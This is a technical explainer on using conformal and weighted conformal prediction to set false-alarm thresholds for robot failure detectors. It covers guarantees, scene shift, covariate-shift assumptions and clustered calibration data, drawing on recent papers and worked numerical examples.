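# Weighted conformal prediction for robot failure detection in new scenes

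## Robot failure detectors and the false-alarm guarantee

A robot failure detector is a program that runs alongside a robot's controller and raises an alarm when the current task looks likely to fail. At each step it computes a failure score, and it raises the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The robot keeps stopping during tasks it would have finished if the threshold is too low, and the alarm comes late or never if it is too high. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses scores from past cases to set thresholds with a known error rate. For a failure detector, it sets the threshold from earlier successful attempts so that at most a chosen share of future successes, such as one in ten, triggers a false alarm. The calculation assumes that future attempts resemble the earlier ones, which is no longer true when the robot moves to a different kitchen or factory. Weighted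 conformal prediction tries to correct for this by giving some of the earlier attempts more weight than others.

### Policies and rollouts

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In imitation learning, the policy is a neural network that engineers fit to recorded human demonstrations. The network takes in camera images and the positions of the robot's joints and gripper, and outputs a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first few movements of the chunk, then takes new images and computes a new chunk.

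A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "pick up the marker and place it in the cup". According to *SAFE* (2025), a paper that presents a failure detector of the same name, developers build these models by adding a component that outputs motor commands to a model already trained on images and text, then training the combined model on large collections of robot data. A single model can then attempt many tasks, including some that its training never covered.

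A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first camera image to success, failure or time-out. Many rollouts fail. *SAFE* gives success rates of 80 to 90% on tasks from the training data and 30 to 60% on new ones. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran three widely used models 50 times on each of ten long simulated tasks, and the models succeeded in 81.4%, 61.4% and 53.8% of their rollouts. Newer models still have this problem. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) call such policies brittle when the lighting, textures or mix of objects changes. A failed rollout can break equipment or hurt someone, so detecting the failure afterwards is of limited use. An alarm during the rollout gives the robot a chance to stop, backtrack or ask for help.

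### Two ways to compute a failure score

*SAFE* takes its score from the policy's own internal activity. Just before the policy outputs an action, its last layer holds a large array of numbers. The detector condenses these into one vector eₜ at each step t and passes the vector to a probe, a small network of one or two layers. The probe learns from successful and failed rollouts of several tasks. In one version it maps each vector to a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running sum

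sₜ = p(e₁) + p(e₂) + … + p(eₜ).

Training pushes this sum towards t in failed rollouts and towards zero in successful ones. Another version uses a network with memory and directly outputs a score between 0 and 1. Both versions of the probe add less than a millisecond per step.

Each rollout has a single training label that applies to all its steps. Ma and colleagues object that a robot usually behaves normally early in a failed rollout, so the probe learns to treat some normal behaviour as failure and raises alarms too early or too late. Podolinsky and colleagues address this problem by training only on the stretch before the failure.

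Failed rollouts are also hard to collect, and they vary a great deal. A robot that has to put a square nut on a peg can drop the nut early, drop it late, leave it tilted or never pick it up. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successes. Its most consistent score, logpZO, measures how unfamiliar the current observation is. A network first learns to map observations from successful rollouts to Gaussian noise along straight lines. For an observation O and a noise sample Z, it learns to predict the displacement Z − O. During a rollout, the detector adds the predicted displacement to the new observation to get a noise estimate Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), where f is the trained network. The score is the squared length of Ẑ. If the observation resembles the training data, Ẑ should look like typical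 Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar observation should put Ẑ farther from the origin, which gives a higher score.

*SAFE* objects that detectors like FAIL-Detect treat unfamiliarity as a sign of failure, even though a general-purpose policy constantly meets unfamiliar situations and copes with many of them. In the paper's simulated tests on tasks outside the training set, a failed rollout scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time with the probe and 71% with an adapted logpZO, where guessing gives 50%. On a real robot, the figures were 64% and 52%. Neither score comes close to separating successes from failures cleanly, and no choice of threshold can fix that.

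### Setting the threshold from successful rollouts

Split conformal prediction uses one dataset to define a failure detector's score and a separate one to set its threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) sets out the method in general form.

1. Train the detector and freeze it.
2. Run the robot until it has produced n successful rollouts that played no part in the training. These are the calibration rollouts.
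3. Reduce each of them to a single rollout score, which the conformal literature calls a nonconformity score. The simplest choice is the highest failure score at any step.
4. Choose α, the acceptable false-alarm rate. Sort the n rollout scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In use, raise the alarm as soon as the failure score exceeds q.

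With n = 50 and α = 0.1, the product 0.9 × 51 is 45.9, so k = 46. The threshold is the 46th smallest calibration score, with four scores above it.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the rollouts stays the same when their order changes. Independent rollouts under identical conditions have this property. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of a new rollout that would succeed if left alone. The frozen detector applies the same function to every rollout, so if the n + 1 rollouts are exchangeable, their scores are too. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. Then Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1. The alarm sounds exactly when Sₙ₊₁ exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score, that is, when its rank is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, which gives

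P(alarm | success) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α,

because k is at least (1−α)(n+1). Ties can only make alarms rarer. In the example the false-alarm rate is 5/51, or 9.8%. The more obvious choice, the 45th of the 50 scores, would give 6/51, or 11.8%, and miss the target.

The proof makes no assumptions about the score's quality or the shape of its distribution, but it requires calibration rollouts that were not used to train or tune the detector. A network trained to give successes low scores will give its own training examples especially low ones, and a threshold based on those would be too strict for new successes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, train and calibrate on the same successful rollouts. They acknowledge that their bound then no longer holds rigorously, but report that reusing the rollouts worked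 well in their experiments. *SAFE* violates the requirement less severely, by calibrating on rollouts from the split that was also used to tune the detector's settings.

### A threshold that changes during the rollout

A constant threshold suits a score whose normal level doesn't change over time. The running sum in *SAFE* can only grow, so a threshold high enough for the end of a successful rollout is almost useless near the start. Functional conformal prediction uses a threshold that varies over time instead. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021) developed it in *The Importance of Being a Band* for data that come as whole curves. *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues both use a one-sided version, since only high scores matter.

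The construction divides the successful rollouts into two groups. From one group comes the mean failure score μₜ at each step, together with a width σₜ that reflects how far successful rollouts stray from the mean at that step. Each rollout in the other group, which has m members, then yields one number, its largest adjusted deviation:

D = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ.

(In their appendix, Xu and colleagues write the difference as mean minus score, but an upper limit needs score minus mean.) Let h be the ⌈(1−α)(m+1)⌉-th smallest of these m numbers. The alarm threshold at step t is μₜ + hσₜ.

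This is one test per rollout, even though the score is checked at every step, because the failure score rises above μₜ + hσₜ at some step if and only if D exceeds h. D is therefore another rollout score with threshold h, and the earlier proof applies with m in place of n. The curves μₜ and σₜ count as part of the frozen detector. Choosing them poorly makes the alarm less sensitive to failures but does not affect the bound on false alarms.

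Setting the limit separately at each step breaks the bound. If the limit at each step is the level that 90% of successful rollouts stay under, one success in ten exceeds it at any given step, and many more exceed it at some point. With ten independent steps, the share would be 65%. Real steps depend on one another, which reduces the effect without removing it. Römer and colleagues compared the options on five tasks with a detector that combines two scores. Step-by-step limits caught 91% of failures but left only 65% of successes free of alarms. The conformal band caught 72% of failures and left 84% of successes free of alarms, while a constant conformal threshold caught 59% and left 87% free of alarms. The tests included altered objects and starting positions, so the figures show the trade-off between the options but do not check the bound.

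Rollouts also differ in length and pace. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) pads each short rollout to a common length by repeating its last score before building the band. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) returns to a constant threshold because execution speed changes with conditions, so the same step number can fall at different stages of the task.

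The band also requires more data, since only the m rollouts in the second group set h. The rank k cannot exceed the number of scores, so a target of α requires at least 1/α − 1 scores, which is nine for 10% and nineteen for 5%. This is a constraint on physical robots. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% in their hardware experiments with between 12 and 23 successes for this step. With 12, setting the limit at the highest calibration score still leaves a false-alarm rate of 1/13, or 7.7%. According to their appendix, they take the plain 95% quantile, without the correction from m to m + 1, which gives a threshold even where the exact rule would give none. The difference hardly matters in simulation, where one of their policies had more than 500 successes per task.

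### What the guarantee covers

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a rollout that would succeed triggers an alarm at any step. Conformal calibration keeps this rate at or below α on average over the random draw of both the new rollout and the calibration rollouts.

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but an engineer typically calibrates only once. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent rollouts and scores without ties, a calibrated detector's long-run false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution across possible calibration sets. With n = 50 and α = 0.1, its mean is 9.8% and its standard deviation is about 4 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in nine gives a detector with a rate above 15%. With 1,000 calibration rollouts, the standard deviation falls below one percentage point. An engineer can also guard against an unlucky calibration set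 by using a somewhat smaller α.

The false-alarm rate is also an average over new rollouts, so it can be much higher for some groups of rollouts than for others. An overall rate of 10% could mean 5% on nine tenths of the successful rollouts and 55% on the remaining tenth, which might come from one hard task among ten.

The bound does not limit how many failures a detector misses. A detector that scored rollouts at random would satisfy it, and at α = 0.1 would catch about one failure in ten. Römer and colleagues state that their result concerns recognizing successes and that a matching result for failures would require failure data. Podolinsky and colleagues list several earlier detectors, including *SAFE*, whose guarantees cover only false alarms. Their own method also bounds the share of missed failures, but it needs failed rollouts in the calibration set, each labeled with the time the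 failure began.

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts, a detector that flags 10% of successes and half of failures raises nine false alarms and five correct ones.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only while new successful rollouts are exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* claims its bound only for successes under the original conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026), a study of failure detection under changed conditions, notes that this assumption often fails when robots are in use. In hardware tests by Xu and colleagues, some detectors calibrated in the original set-up flagged most successful rollouts after the scene changed.

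## False alarms when the robot moves to new scenes

In a new scene, a modest rise in the scores of successful rollouts can push the false-alarm rate far above its target. If these scores are normally distributed and the target is 5%, a rise of one standard deviation in every score increases the false-alarm rate to 26%. A rise of two standard deviations increases it to 64%, and three to 91%. If the scores of successes fall instead, the rate stays below its target, but failures may also score lower and go undetected.

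### A crumpled towel and a green towel

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on a station with two Franka robot arms. In one task, the robot folds a red towel twice and pushes it to the corner of the table. The new scene for this task had a crumpled towel instead of a flat one, with a blue spatula beside it. The policy's training data had no spatula and few or no crumpled towels (the paper gives both accounts). In the other task, one arm sets a fallen cup upright while the other wipes up the spill with a white towel and puts the towel back. The new scene for this task had a green towel, which was also absent from the training data.

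The changes hurt the policies themselves. The success rate in folding fell from 96% to 58%. One of the two wiping policies fell from 82% to 52%, and the other succeeded in 76% of its rollouts with the green towel.

Xu and colleagues then compared two alarm bands, both with a target of 5%. They built one from successes in the old scene and tested it on 50 rollouts in each new scene. They built the other from 17 to 20 successes in the new scene and tested it on 20 further rollouts there. With the old-scene band, most of the failure scores they tried did worse in the new scenes. In the worst cases, nearly every successful rollout set off a false alarm, which would have stopped the robot before it finished the task. The new-scene bands did better.

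The direction of this result is clearer than its size. The 20 test rollouts for each new-scene band included only 9 to 18 successes, so one more or one fewer false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. The height of each band was based on only 13 or 14 calibration successes, but an exact 5% guarantee needs 19. Estimating the band's mean takes another 6. To collect all 25 with a policy that succeeds 52% of the time, an engineer would need about 48 attempts in every new scene, and someone would have to judge the outcome of each.

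In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised the outside camera by 10 cm partway through each rollout, as if someone had bumped it, and ran one type of policy 2,000 times on each of four tasks. They report that the old-scene bands still worked well, even though success fell from 85% to 63% on a task where two arms pass a hammer between them and from 77% to 53% on one where the robot assembles a frame. A policy can evidently fail much more often without its remaining successes getting much more unusual scores from the detector.

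Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the real-robot policies, which they found more sensitive to the changes. Two other differences may have contributed. Every simulated rollout began with the camera in its old position, whereas the towels and the spatula were visible from the first image. The simulated bands for this type of policy were also calibrated on far more rollouts.

### False-alarm rates on new tasks

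Podolinsky and colleagues report actual false-alarm rates, though for new tasks. They calibrated the detector on one set of simulated tasks and tested it on tasks absent from both its training and its calibration. In the mildest version only the individual tasks were new, and in the hardest a whole skill was new, such as pushing buttons or stacking objects.

The VLA-TuG paper sets the threshold in three ways: as a constant conformal threshold, as a functional conformal band, and with Learn-then-Test, which its own detector uses. Learn-then-Test checks a grid of candidate thresholds. It accepts one only if so few successful calibration runs trigger alarms that this result would be very unlikely if the true false-alarm rate were above the target. With the paper's settings of 80 successful calibration runs and a 20% target, at most six of the 80 may trigger an alarm, compared with 15 under the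 ordinary conformal rule. An accepted threshold must also pass a similar test for catching a chosen share of failures before they happen. If no candidate passes both tests, the method returns no threshold.

| Target | Method | False-alarm rate, old tasks | False-alarm rate, new tasks | Runs that met the target on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Learn-then-Test | 5.3% | 9.8% | 6 of 7 |
| 15% | Constant conformal threshold | 14.2% | 25.8% | 2 of 14 |
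| 15% | Functional conformal band | 13.2% | 21.9% | 4 of 14 |
| 30% | Learn-then-Test | 15.2% | 24.5% | 6 of 7 |
| 30% | Constant conformal threshold | 28.6% | 56.9% | 0 of 14 |
| 30% | Functional conformal band | 27.8% | 54.1% | 1 of 14 |
| 50% | Learn-then-Test | 31.1% | 59.2% | 4 of 10 |
| 50% | Constant conformal threshold | 46.1% | 79.2% | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | Functional conformal band | 49.0% | 83.1% | 0 of 14 |

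In their summary, Podolinsky and colleagues report that the false-alarm target was met on new tasks in 40–86% of the runs for which Learn-then-Test gave a threshold, compared with 0–21% for the baselines. The baseline range covers only the constant threshold at targets of 15% and above. The functional band met the target in up to 29% of runs. At a 10% target, the constant threshold succeeded in half of the runs, while Learn-then-Test never gave a threshold.

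Even on old tasks, the constant threshold met its target in only 57–71% of runs. That is roughly what one should expect, since some calibration sets land above the target and others below it. On new tasks the share fell to 0–21%, and this drop should be measured from 57–71% rather than from 100%.

False-alarm rates rose by a similar factor for all three methods, with every rate in the table between 1.6 and 2 times as high on new tasks as on old ones. Learn-then-Test met its targets more often because it started further below them, but as a result it caught fewer failures in time. At the 30% target, it caught 51% of failures on new tasks in time, compared with 77% for the constant threshold. Its averages also leave out the runs in which it gave no threshold, which makes it look somewhat better in the comparison. The 14 runs used only ten distinct sets of new tasks, so Podolinsky and colleagues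 treat the shares as trends.

The results show that a threshold can fail badly outside its calibration conditions, but it is uncertain how much of this carries over to new scenes. Pushing a button after calibration on stacking involves different movements and a different instruction, while folding the same towel in another kitchen involves neither. A new scene could do more or less damage than a new skill.

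*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also tests an adapted version of logpZO, the FAIL-Detect score that measures unfamiliarity, on new tasks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was lower on new tasks than on familiar ones in four of five comparisons and higher in the fifth. With one simulated policy, for example, it fell from 0.79 to 0.68. Because balanced accuracy combines missed failures and false alarms, the drop can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

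### The same task with objects moved or recoloured

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* comes closer to testing a change of scene alone. Its detector runs five versions of the policy, the original and four with small random changes to the weights, and uses the disagreement between their planned actions as the failure score. The tests use LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that keeps each task the same but moves the objects, alters the surroundings or changes how an object looks. The paper sets the threshold using 50 successful rollouts under the original conditions, with a target false alarm rate of 5%, and keeps it fixed across 6,000 rollouts in 12 sets of altered scenes.

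In simulations by Xu and colleagues, bumping the camera lengthened the average time for putting a square nut on a peg from 151 steps to 195, while the time for moving a can stayed at 116. Such changes in pace are why the perturbation paper keeps its threshold constant over time. A constant threshold doesn't depend on the robot's pace, but if the scores of successful runs rise in the new scene, they can cross it as easily as one that varies over time.

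The paper reports balanced accuracy rather than false-alarm rates, but its numbers are enough to work out a range for those rates. In the best of the 12 sets, where objects looked different, balanced accuracy was 0.905, so the false-alarm rate was at most 19%. In the worst set, where objects had moved, balanced accuracy was 0.613. The paper also indicates that in every set the detector caught at least 40% of failures and raised no alarm on at least 40% of successes. The false-alarm rate in the worst set was therefore between 17% and 60%, well above the 5% target.

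A small test on a real robot went better. The policy learned to put a green cup in a box, and the threshold came from 20 successful rollouts with that cup. The test used a black cup, with 30 successful rollouts and 20 failed ones. The perturbation score's balanced accuracy of 0.825 implies at most nine false alarms. Another score, which measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal activity looks, reached 0.908, which is possible only with one or four false alarms. The old-scene threshold on this unfamiliarity score therefore still raised few false alarms, although a new cup colour sounds about as drastic as a new towel colour, so an engineer can't tell from a description of the change whether the threshold will still work.

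### Whether a clumsy success is a success

Xu and colleagues suggest that the false alarms on their hardware came from slow or jerky movement. The robot often moved this way in the new scenes even when it completed its task, and such rollouts had higher scores than successes in the old scene. They also suggest that these rollouts should perhaps count as failures, in which case the alarms would be correct.

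The usual definition of a false alarm, used in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), is stricter and includes any alarm during a successful rollout. *EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after deployment, defends labels that depend only on the task's outcome, because a human who takes over from a policy that is doing well disrupts its work. Römer and colleagues built a similar view into their detector, which raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain.

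The suggestion still has some merit. A robot that takes three times as long as planned may be useless on a production line, and jerky movements near people or glassware are a hazard even if the towel ends up folded. Other researchers already include limits on time or planning rounds in their definition of success. Podolinsky and colleagues count a rollout as failed if the robot behaves sensibly but runs out of time, and in the black-cup test a rollout failed if it was not complete after 35 rounds of planning. For their hardware tasks, Xu and colleagues describe criteria that concern only the final state, such as where the towel lies and whether the spill is gone.

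Researchers would have to fix a stricter definition of success before looking at the alarms, though, and base it on something other than the failure score. If a high score were enough to show that a success was too clumsy to count, no alarm could be false. A time limit is clearly separate from the score. Smoothness is less clearly separate, because one of the failure scores that Xu and colleagues test measures how smooth the planned actions are.

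The same definition must apply to the calibration rollouts. Slow and jerky successes are likely to be among the highest-scoring ones, so removing them from the old-scene data as well lowers the threshold, and the detector raises more alarms. The new-scene bands that Xu and colleagues recommend instead keep these successes in the calibration data, so they count as normal for that scene. An engineer has to choose one approach, because a rollout cannot be both a failure and an example of acceptable behaviour.

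Relabelling rollouts changes the false-alarm rate but not the operator's workload. In the crumpled-towel scene, 29 of 50 rollouts succeeded. A detector that flagged all 21 failures and 26 of the successes would have a false-alarm rate of 90%. If an evaluator then decided that 20 of the flagged successes were too clumsy to count, nine successes would remain, six of them flagged. The rate would drop to 67%, but the operator would still receive 47 alarms in 50 rollouts.

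## When a change of scene counts as covariate shift

Weighted conformal prediction reuses the old calibration rollouts, so engineers don't have to collect new successful rollouts in every scene. It assumes that the change of scene is a covariate shift, meaning some situations become more common and others rarer, but what tends to happen in each situation stays the same.

### The premise

The covariate X is whatever the engineer knows about a rollout before its outcome and uses to compare old scenes with new ones. It could be the amount of clutter on the table or the entire first camera image. The outcome is a pair (V, S), where V is the rollout score, written as S in the earlier proof, and S is now 1 for a rollout that would succeed if left alone and 0 for one that would fail. P stands for probabilities in old scenes and Q for those in new ones.

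Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define covariate shift by how the data arise. Applied to a failure detector, their definition reads:

- in old scenes, X follows a density p(x), and (V, S) then follows K(· | X);
- in new scenes, X follows a different density q(x), and (V, S) then follows the same K(· | X).

Here K(· | x) is the joint distribution of score and success among rollouts whose covariate equals x. It depends on everything besides X that can affect the score or success, including the policy, the detector, the physics of the objects and the people nearby. The policy and the detector must stay fixed because retraining the policy changes how the robot moves from the same starting image, and retraining the detector changes the scores given to the same movements.

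Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on what X includes. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) study a world model, a network that predicts the next camera frame from recent frames and the robot's action. They treat a change of policy as a covariate shift because their X includes the action, and the physics that turns an action into the next frame stays the same. If a failure detector's X is the first image, the policy is part of K, so replacing the policy breaks the assumption that K stays fixed.

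If the premise holds, the joint density of a rollout is q(x)K(v, s | x) in new scenes and p(x)K(v, s | x) in old ones. Dividing the first by the second cancels K and leaves the likelihood ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). This ratio depends only on X, so rollouts without outcome labels are enough to estimate it.

Suppose that 80% of old rollouts start at a clear table and 20% at a cluttered one, while in new scenes 30% start at a clear table and 70% at a cluttered one. In both old and new scenes, the robot succeeds in 90% of rollouts at clear tables and 50% at cluttered ones. The alarm threshold flags 5% of the successes at clear tables and 46% of those at cluttered ones. The false-alarm rate is then 10% in old scenes and 28% in new ones, although the robot performs no worse at either type of table. This is a covariate shift with clutter as X. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for clear tables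 and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for cluttered ones.

Published demonstrations of weighting often ensure that its premise holds by resampling existing data. Tibshirani and colleagues took measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections and drew some of them more often than others to imitate a shift. Mittal and Gupta did the same with 192 recorded movements of a real Franka arm, favouring small movements for calibration and large ones for testing. Under their strongest shift, prediction sets meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so 55% of the time without weights and 91% with the correct weights. These experiments confirm that weighting works when its premise is true, but resampling old data can't show whether the premise holds when a robot moves to another kitchen.

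### Calibrating on successes only

The calibration set contains only successful rollouts, so the weights must make old successes resemble new successes. Let s(x) be the probability of success at covariate x, which the premise makes the same in old and new scenes. By Bayes' rule, the densities of X among successes are

p(x | S = 1) = p(x)s(x)/P(S = 1) and q(x | S = 1) = q(x)s(x)/Q(S = 1).

Dividing the new density by the old one cancels s(x) and gives the success-conditional ratio:

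q(x | S = 1)/p(x | S = 1) = w(x) · P(S = 1)/Q(S = 1).

The extra factor is the old success rate divided by the new one. Finding the new success rate requires judging new rollouts, but the factor is the same for every x. Weighted conformal prediction divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so an unknown constant cancels, as Tibshirani and colleagues note. The engineer can therefore use w(x) unchanged, without outcome labels from new scenes.

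The clutter example shows this. The success rate is 82% in old scenes and 62% in new ones. Cluttered tables account for 12% of successes in old scenes and 56% in new ones, a new-to-old ratio of 4.63. The same ratio for clear tables is 0.50. Both ratios are about 1.32 times the corresponding w(x), and this factor is the old success rate divided by the new one (0.82/0.62).

Estimating w(x) requires old failures as well as successes, because p(x) describes all old rollouts. Comparing first images from only the successful old rollouts with those from all new rollouts would instead estimate w(x)·P(S = 1)/s(x). The factor 1/s(x) varies with x and gives too much weight to hard situations. In the example, a success at a cluttered table would count 17 times as much as one at a clear table, instead of about nine times.

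Other work that calibrates on a single class of data applies the covariate-shift condition directly to that class. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) does this for outlier detection, where the calibration data contain only normal cases. In one of its examples, the curators of a reference panel of normal transactions picked more women to balance the sample.

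For a robot, this condition on successes is weaker than the full premise. The scores of successful rollouts must keep the same distribution at each x, but the probability of success may change by a factor that is the same at every x, because that factor is another constant that cancels. Xu and colleagues may have come close to this case when they raised the camera partway through their simulated rollouts. With the first image as X, w(x) was 1 everywhere, because the camera had not yet moved. The robot succeeded less often, so the full premise was false, yet the old alarm bands still worked well.

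### How much the covariate should contain

The smallest useful X is a short list of scene descriptors, such as the light level and the number of objects on the table. Old scenes are likely to include most combinations of a few descriptors. But a short list requires a stronger assumption, that among rollouts with the same light and clutter, nothing else that affects the robot differs in frequency between old and new scenes. The green towel in the hardware tests by Xu and colleagues shows how easily this can fail. A table with a green towel can have the same light and clutter as one with a white towel, but if the policy handles the green towel differently, K has changed.

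The first image and the instruction together form a much richer covariate. They record the colour of the towel, the positions of objects and the angle of the camera, so a change in how often any of these occur is a change in X and doesn't break the premise. But no old rollout started with a green towel, so overlap fails and there is nothing to reweight. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) likewise notes that, in anomaly detection with weighted scores, reweighting cannot correct for regions that the calibration data do not cover. Leaving colour out of X doesn't solve the problem, because the towel then breaks the premise.

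The largest option for X is the whole observation stream, everything the detector reads from the first step to the last. The detector computes V from this stream, so V given X follows the same rule in any scene. If an evaluator can also judge success from the stream, S follows a fixed rule too, and the premise holds automatically. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning to classify recorded trajectories in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*. They call the premise natural because a trajectory's label depends only on the trajectory and a written specification, not on the operating conditions. However, they compute weights from an embedding of each trajectory, a list of numbers. The premise is not guaranteed for embeddings, because two trajectories with the same embedding can have different labels.

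A more basic problem with using the whole stream as X is that it is complete only when the rollout is over, which is too late for an alarm. The weighted threshold depends on the new rollout's own weight, which can't be computed until then. An engineer could instead use the first two seconds as X and start the detector after that, but it would miss any failures in those two seconds.

Adding information to X usually makes the covariate shift premise easier to believe, although no theorem guarantees it. However, it can never improve overlap and may make it fail. If every possible new stream could also have occurred in old scenes, then so could every new first image and every new combination of descriptors. The reverse does not hold, because two kitchens with equally cluttered tables may never produce the same image, let alone the same few hundred images in a row.

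The first image and the instruction are the most practical of the three choices because they are available before the robot moves and cover most of what a person would mean by a new scene. The main objection is that they can miss differences the camera cannot see.

### Causes that the first image does not show

Let U be something that affects a rollout but is not part of X, such as the weight of a bottle. The outcome distribution at covariate x is then an average over the possible values of U:

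K(v, s | x) = Σᵤ K(v, s | x, u) · P(u | x).

A hidden cause u is a problem only when Q(u | x) differs from P(u | x). For example, if old scenes contained full and empty bottles that looked alike, the calibration scores already reflect that mixture, and the problem arises only if the mixture changes in the new scenes.

Dimmer light is the easiest case. It is visible in the first image, and if some old rollouts also took place in dim light, weighting can give them more influence. The covariate shift assumption would fail if the light tended to change after the first image, for instance because the lamps in the new building switch off automatically.

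A heavier object is a harder case. If the old bottles were mostly empty, the new ones are mostly full, and the plastic is opaque, the first images look the same but the robot's grip slips more often. Even successful rollouts may be slower and less steady, and such successes tend to score high.

A slippery worktop can have the same effect. Suppose that 10% of old kitchens have a slippery worktop that looks like any other, and that success is equally likely on both surfaces. The threshold flags 5% of successes on normal worktops and 55% on slippery ones, so the overall false-alarm rate is 10%. If 60% of the new kitchens have slippery worktops, the rate rises to 35%. The first images have the same distribution as before, so w(x) = 1 for every image and weighting does not change the threshold.

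Suppose 10% of worktops are slippery in one group of new kitchens and 60% are in another. If slipperiness is not visible, both groups produce the same distribution of first images, so any method that sees only those images and the old data must set the same thresholds for both. The correct thresholds differ, so the method will be wrong for at least one group. Collecting more first images or using a better image model would not fix this. Shine on a wet worktop can partly reveal that it is slippery, but this helps only if shine and slipperiness occur together as often in new scenes as in old ones.

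Human intervention is a further complication because the first image may show someone standing at the table but can't show whether they will reach for the cup halfway through. People rarely do this in a laboratory but may do it often in a family kitchen. Intervention can also hide whether the robot would have succeeded if left alone, which determines whether the rollout counts toward the false-alarm rate. If staff in the old scenes took over mainly when the robot looked clumsy, the calibration set lacks clumsy successes and the threshold is too low for kitchens where nobody steps in.

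An engineer can make some hidden causes part of X by measuring them. For example, a scale can weigh the bottle before the task, and an installer can record the worktop material. Otherwise, checking the covariate shift assumption requires evidence beyond the first images. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) tests the assumption using observed outcomes.

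### A population of kitchens and one particular kitchen

"New scenes" can mean the several hundred kitchens a company will serve next year or a single kitchen. The covariate-shift assumption is much easier to defend for the large group. If 10% of the worktops in those kitchens are slippery, as in the old kitchens, then U has the same distribution as before and the false-alarm rate across all the new kitchens is 10%.

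In any single kitchen, the false alarm rate among successful rollouts is 55% if the worktop is slippery and 5% if it isn't. The old mixture describes neither case. A kitchen with a slippery worktop will keep the 55% rate for as long as the threshold stays the same. The guarantee still holds, but only as an average over kitchens.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, prove that no general method can remove this limitation. They require prediction intervals to reach their target coverage with high probability in each particular environment, whatever the distributions are and without outcomes from that environment. If no single environment has positive probability and the intervals have the same width throughout an environment, they must almost always be infinitely wide. The counterpart for a failure detector is an infinite threshold,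 which prevents all false alarms but also misses every failure.

The same paper gives an intermediate guarantee. Suppose an engineer has 50 successful rollouts from each of 20 kitchens. The method first finds a separate conformal threshold for each kitchen, which at α = 10% is its 46th smallest score. It then applies the conformal rule to these 20 thresholds at the 90% level and takes the 19th smallest, since 0.9 × 21 rounds up to 19. With at least 90% probability over the draw of the kitchens and their rollouts, this threshold flags at most 10% of the successful rollouts observed in the next kitchen. It may still flag more than that in an unusual kitchen, but the engineer now has a limit on how common such kitchens are.

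This guarantee relies on the old and new kitchens being exchangeable draws from one population. That condition is not met when a robot team calibrates in university laboratories and then moves to family homes.

### Twenty kitchens with 50 rollouts each

The basic weighted method assumes that the calibration rollouts are independent draws from the old scenes. Rollouts from one kitchen share its worktop, lamps and cups, so their scores tend to be high or low together. Fifty successful rollouts from each of 20 kitchens are therefore not equivalent to 1,000 independent rollouts.

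Suppose the engineer wants to estimate the share of successful rollouts whose scores exceed a given threshold, and the true share is 5% in normal kitchens and 55% in kitchens with slippery worktops. For two successful rollouts from the same kitchen, whether one exceeds the threshold has a correlation of ρ = 0.25 with whether the other does. With 50 rollouts per kitchen, the variance of the estimated share is 1 + 49ρ = 13.25 times what it would be if the rollouts were independent, so the 1,000 rollouts give an estimate about as precise as 75 independent ones would. There is also a 12% chance that none of the 20 kitchens has a slippery worktop, in which case the calibration scores show no sign of the problem, however many rollouts come from each kitchen.

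Clustering also affects the guarantee. In the extreme case, all rollouts from the same kitchen have the same score, and no two kitchens share a score. With a target of 1%, the ordinary rule picks the 991st-smallest of the 1,000 scores, which belongs to the highest-scoring kitchen. A new kitchen's score exceeds it with probability 1/21, so the false-alarm rate is 4.8%.

Statisticians have studied the same structure in schools and clinics. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) give the example of using data on pupils from several classrooms to predict the test score of a pupil from a classroom not in the study. They replace ordinary exchangeability with hierarchical exchangeability, which requires the groups to be exchangeable with one another and the members within each group to be exchangeable too.

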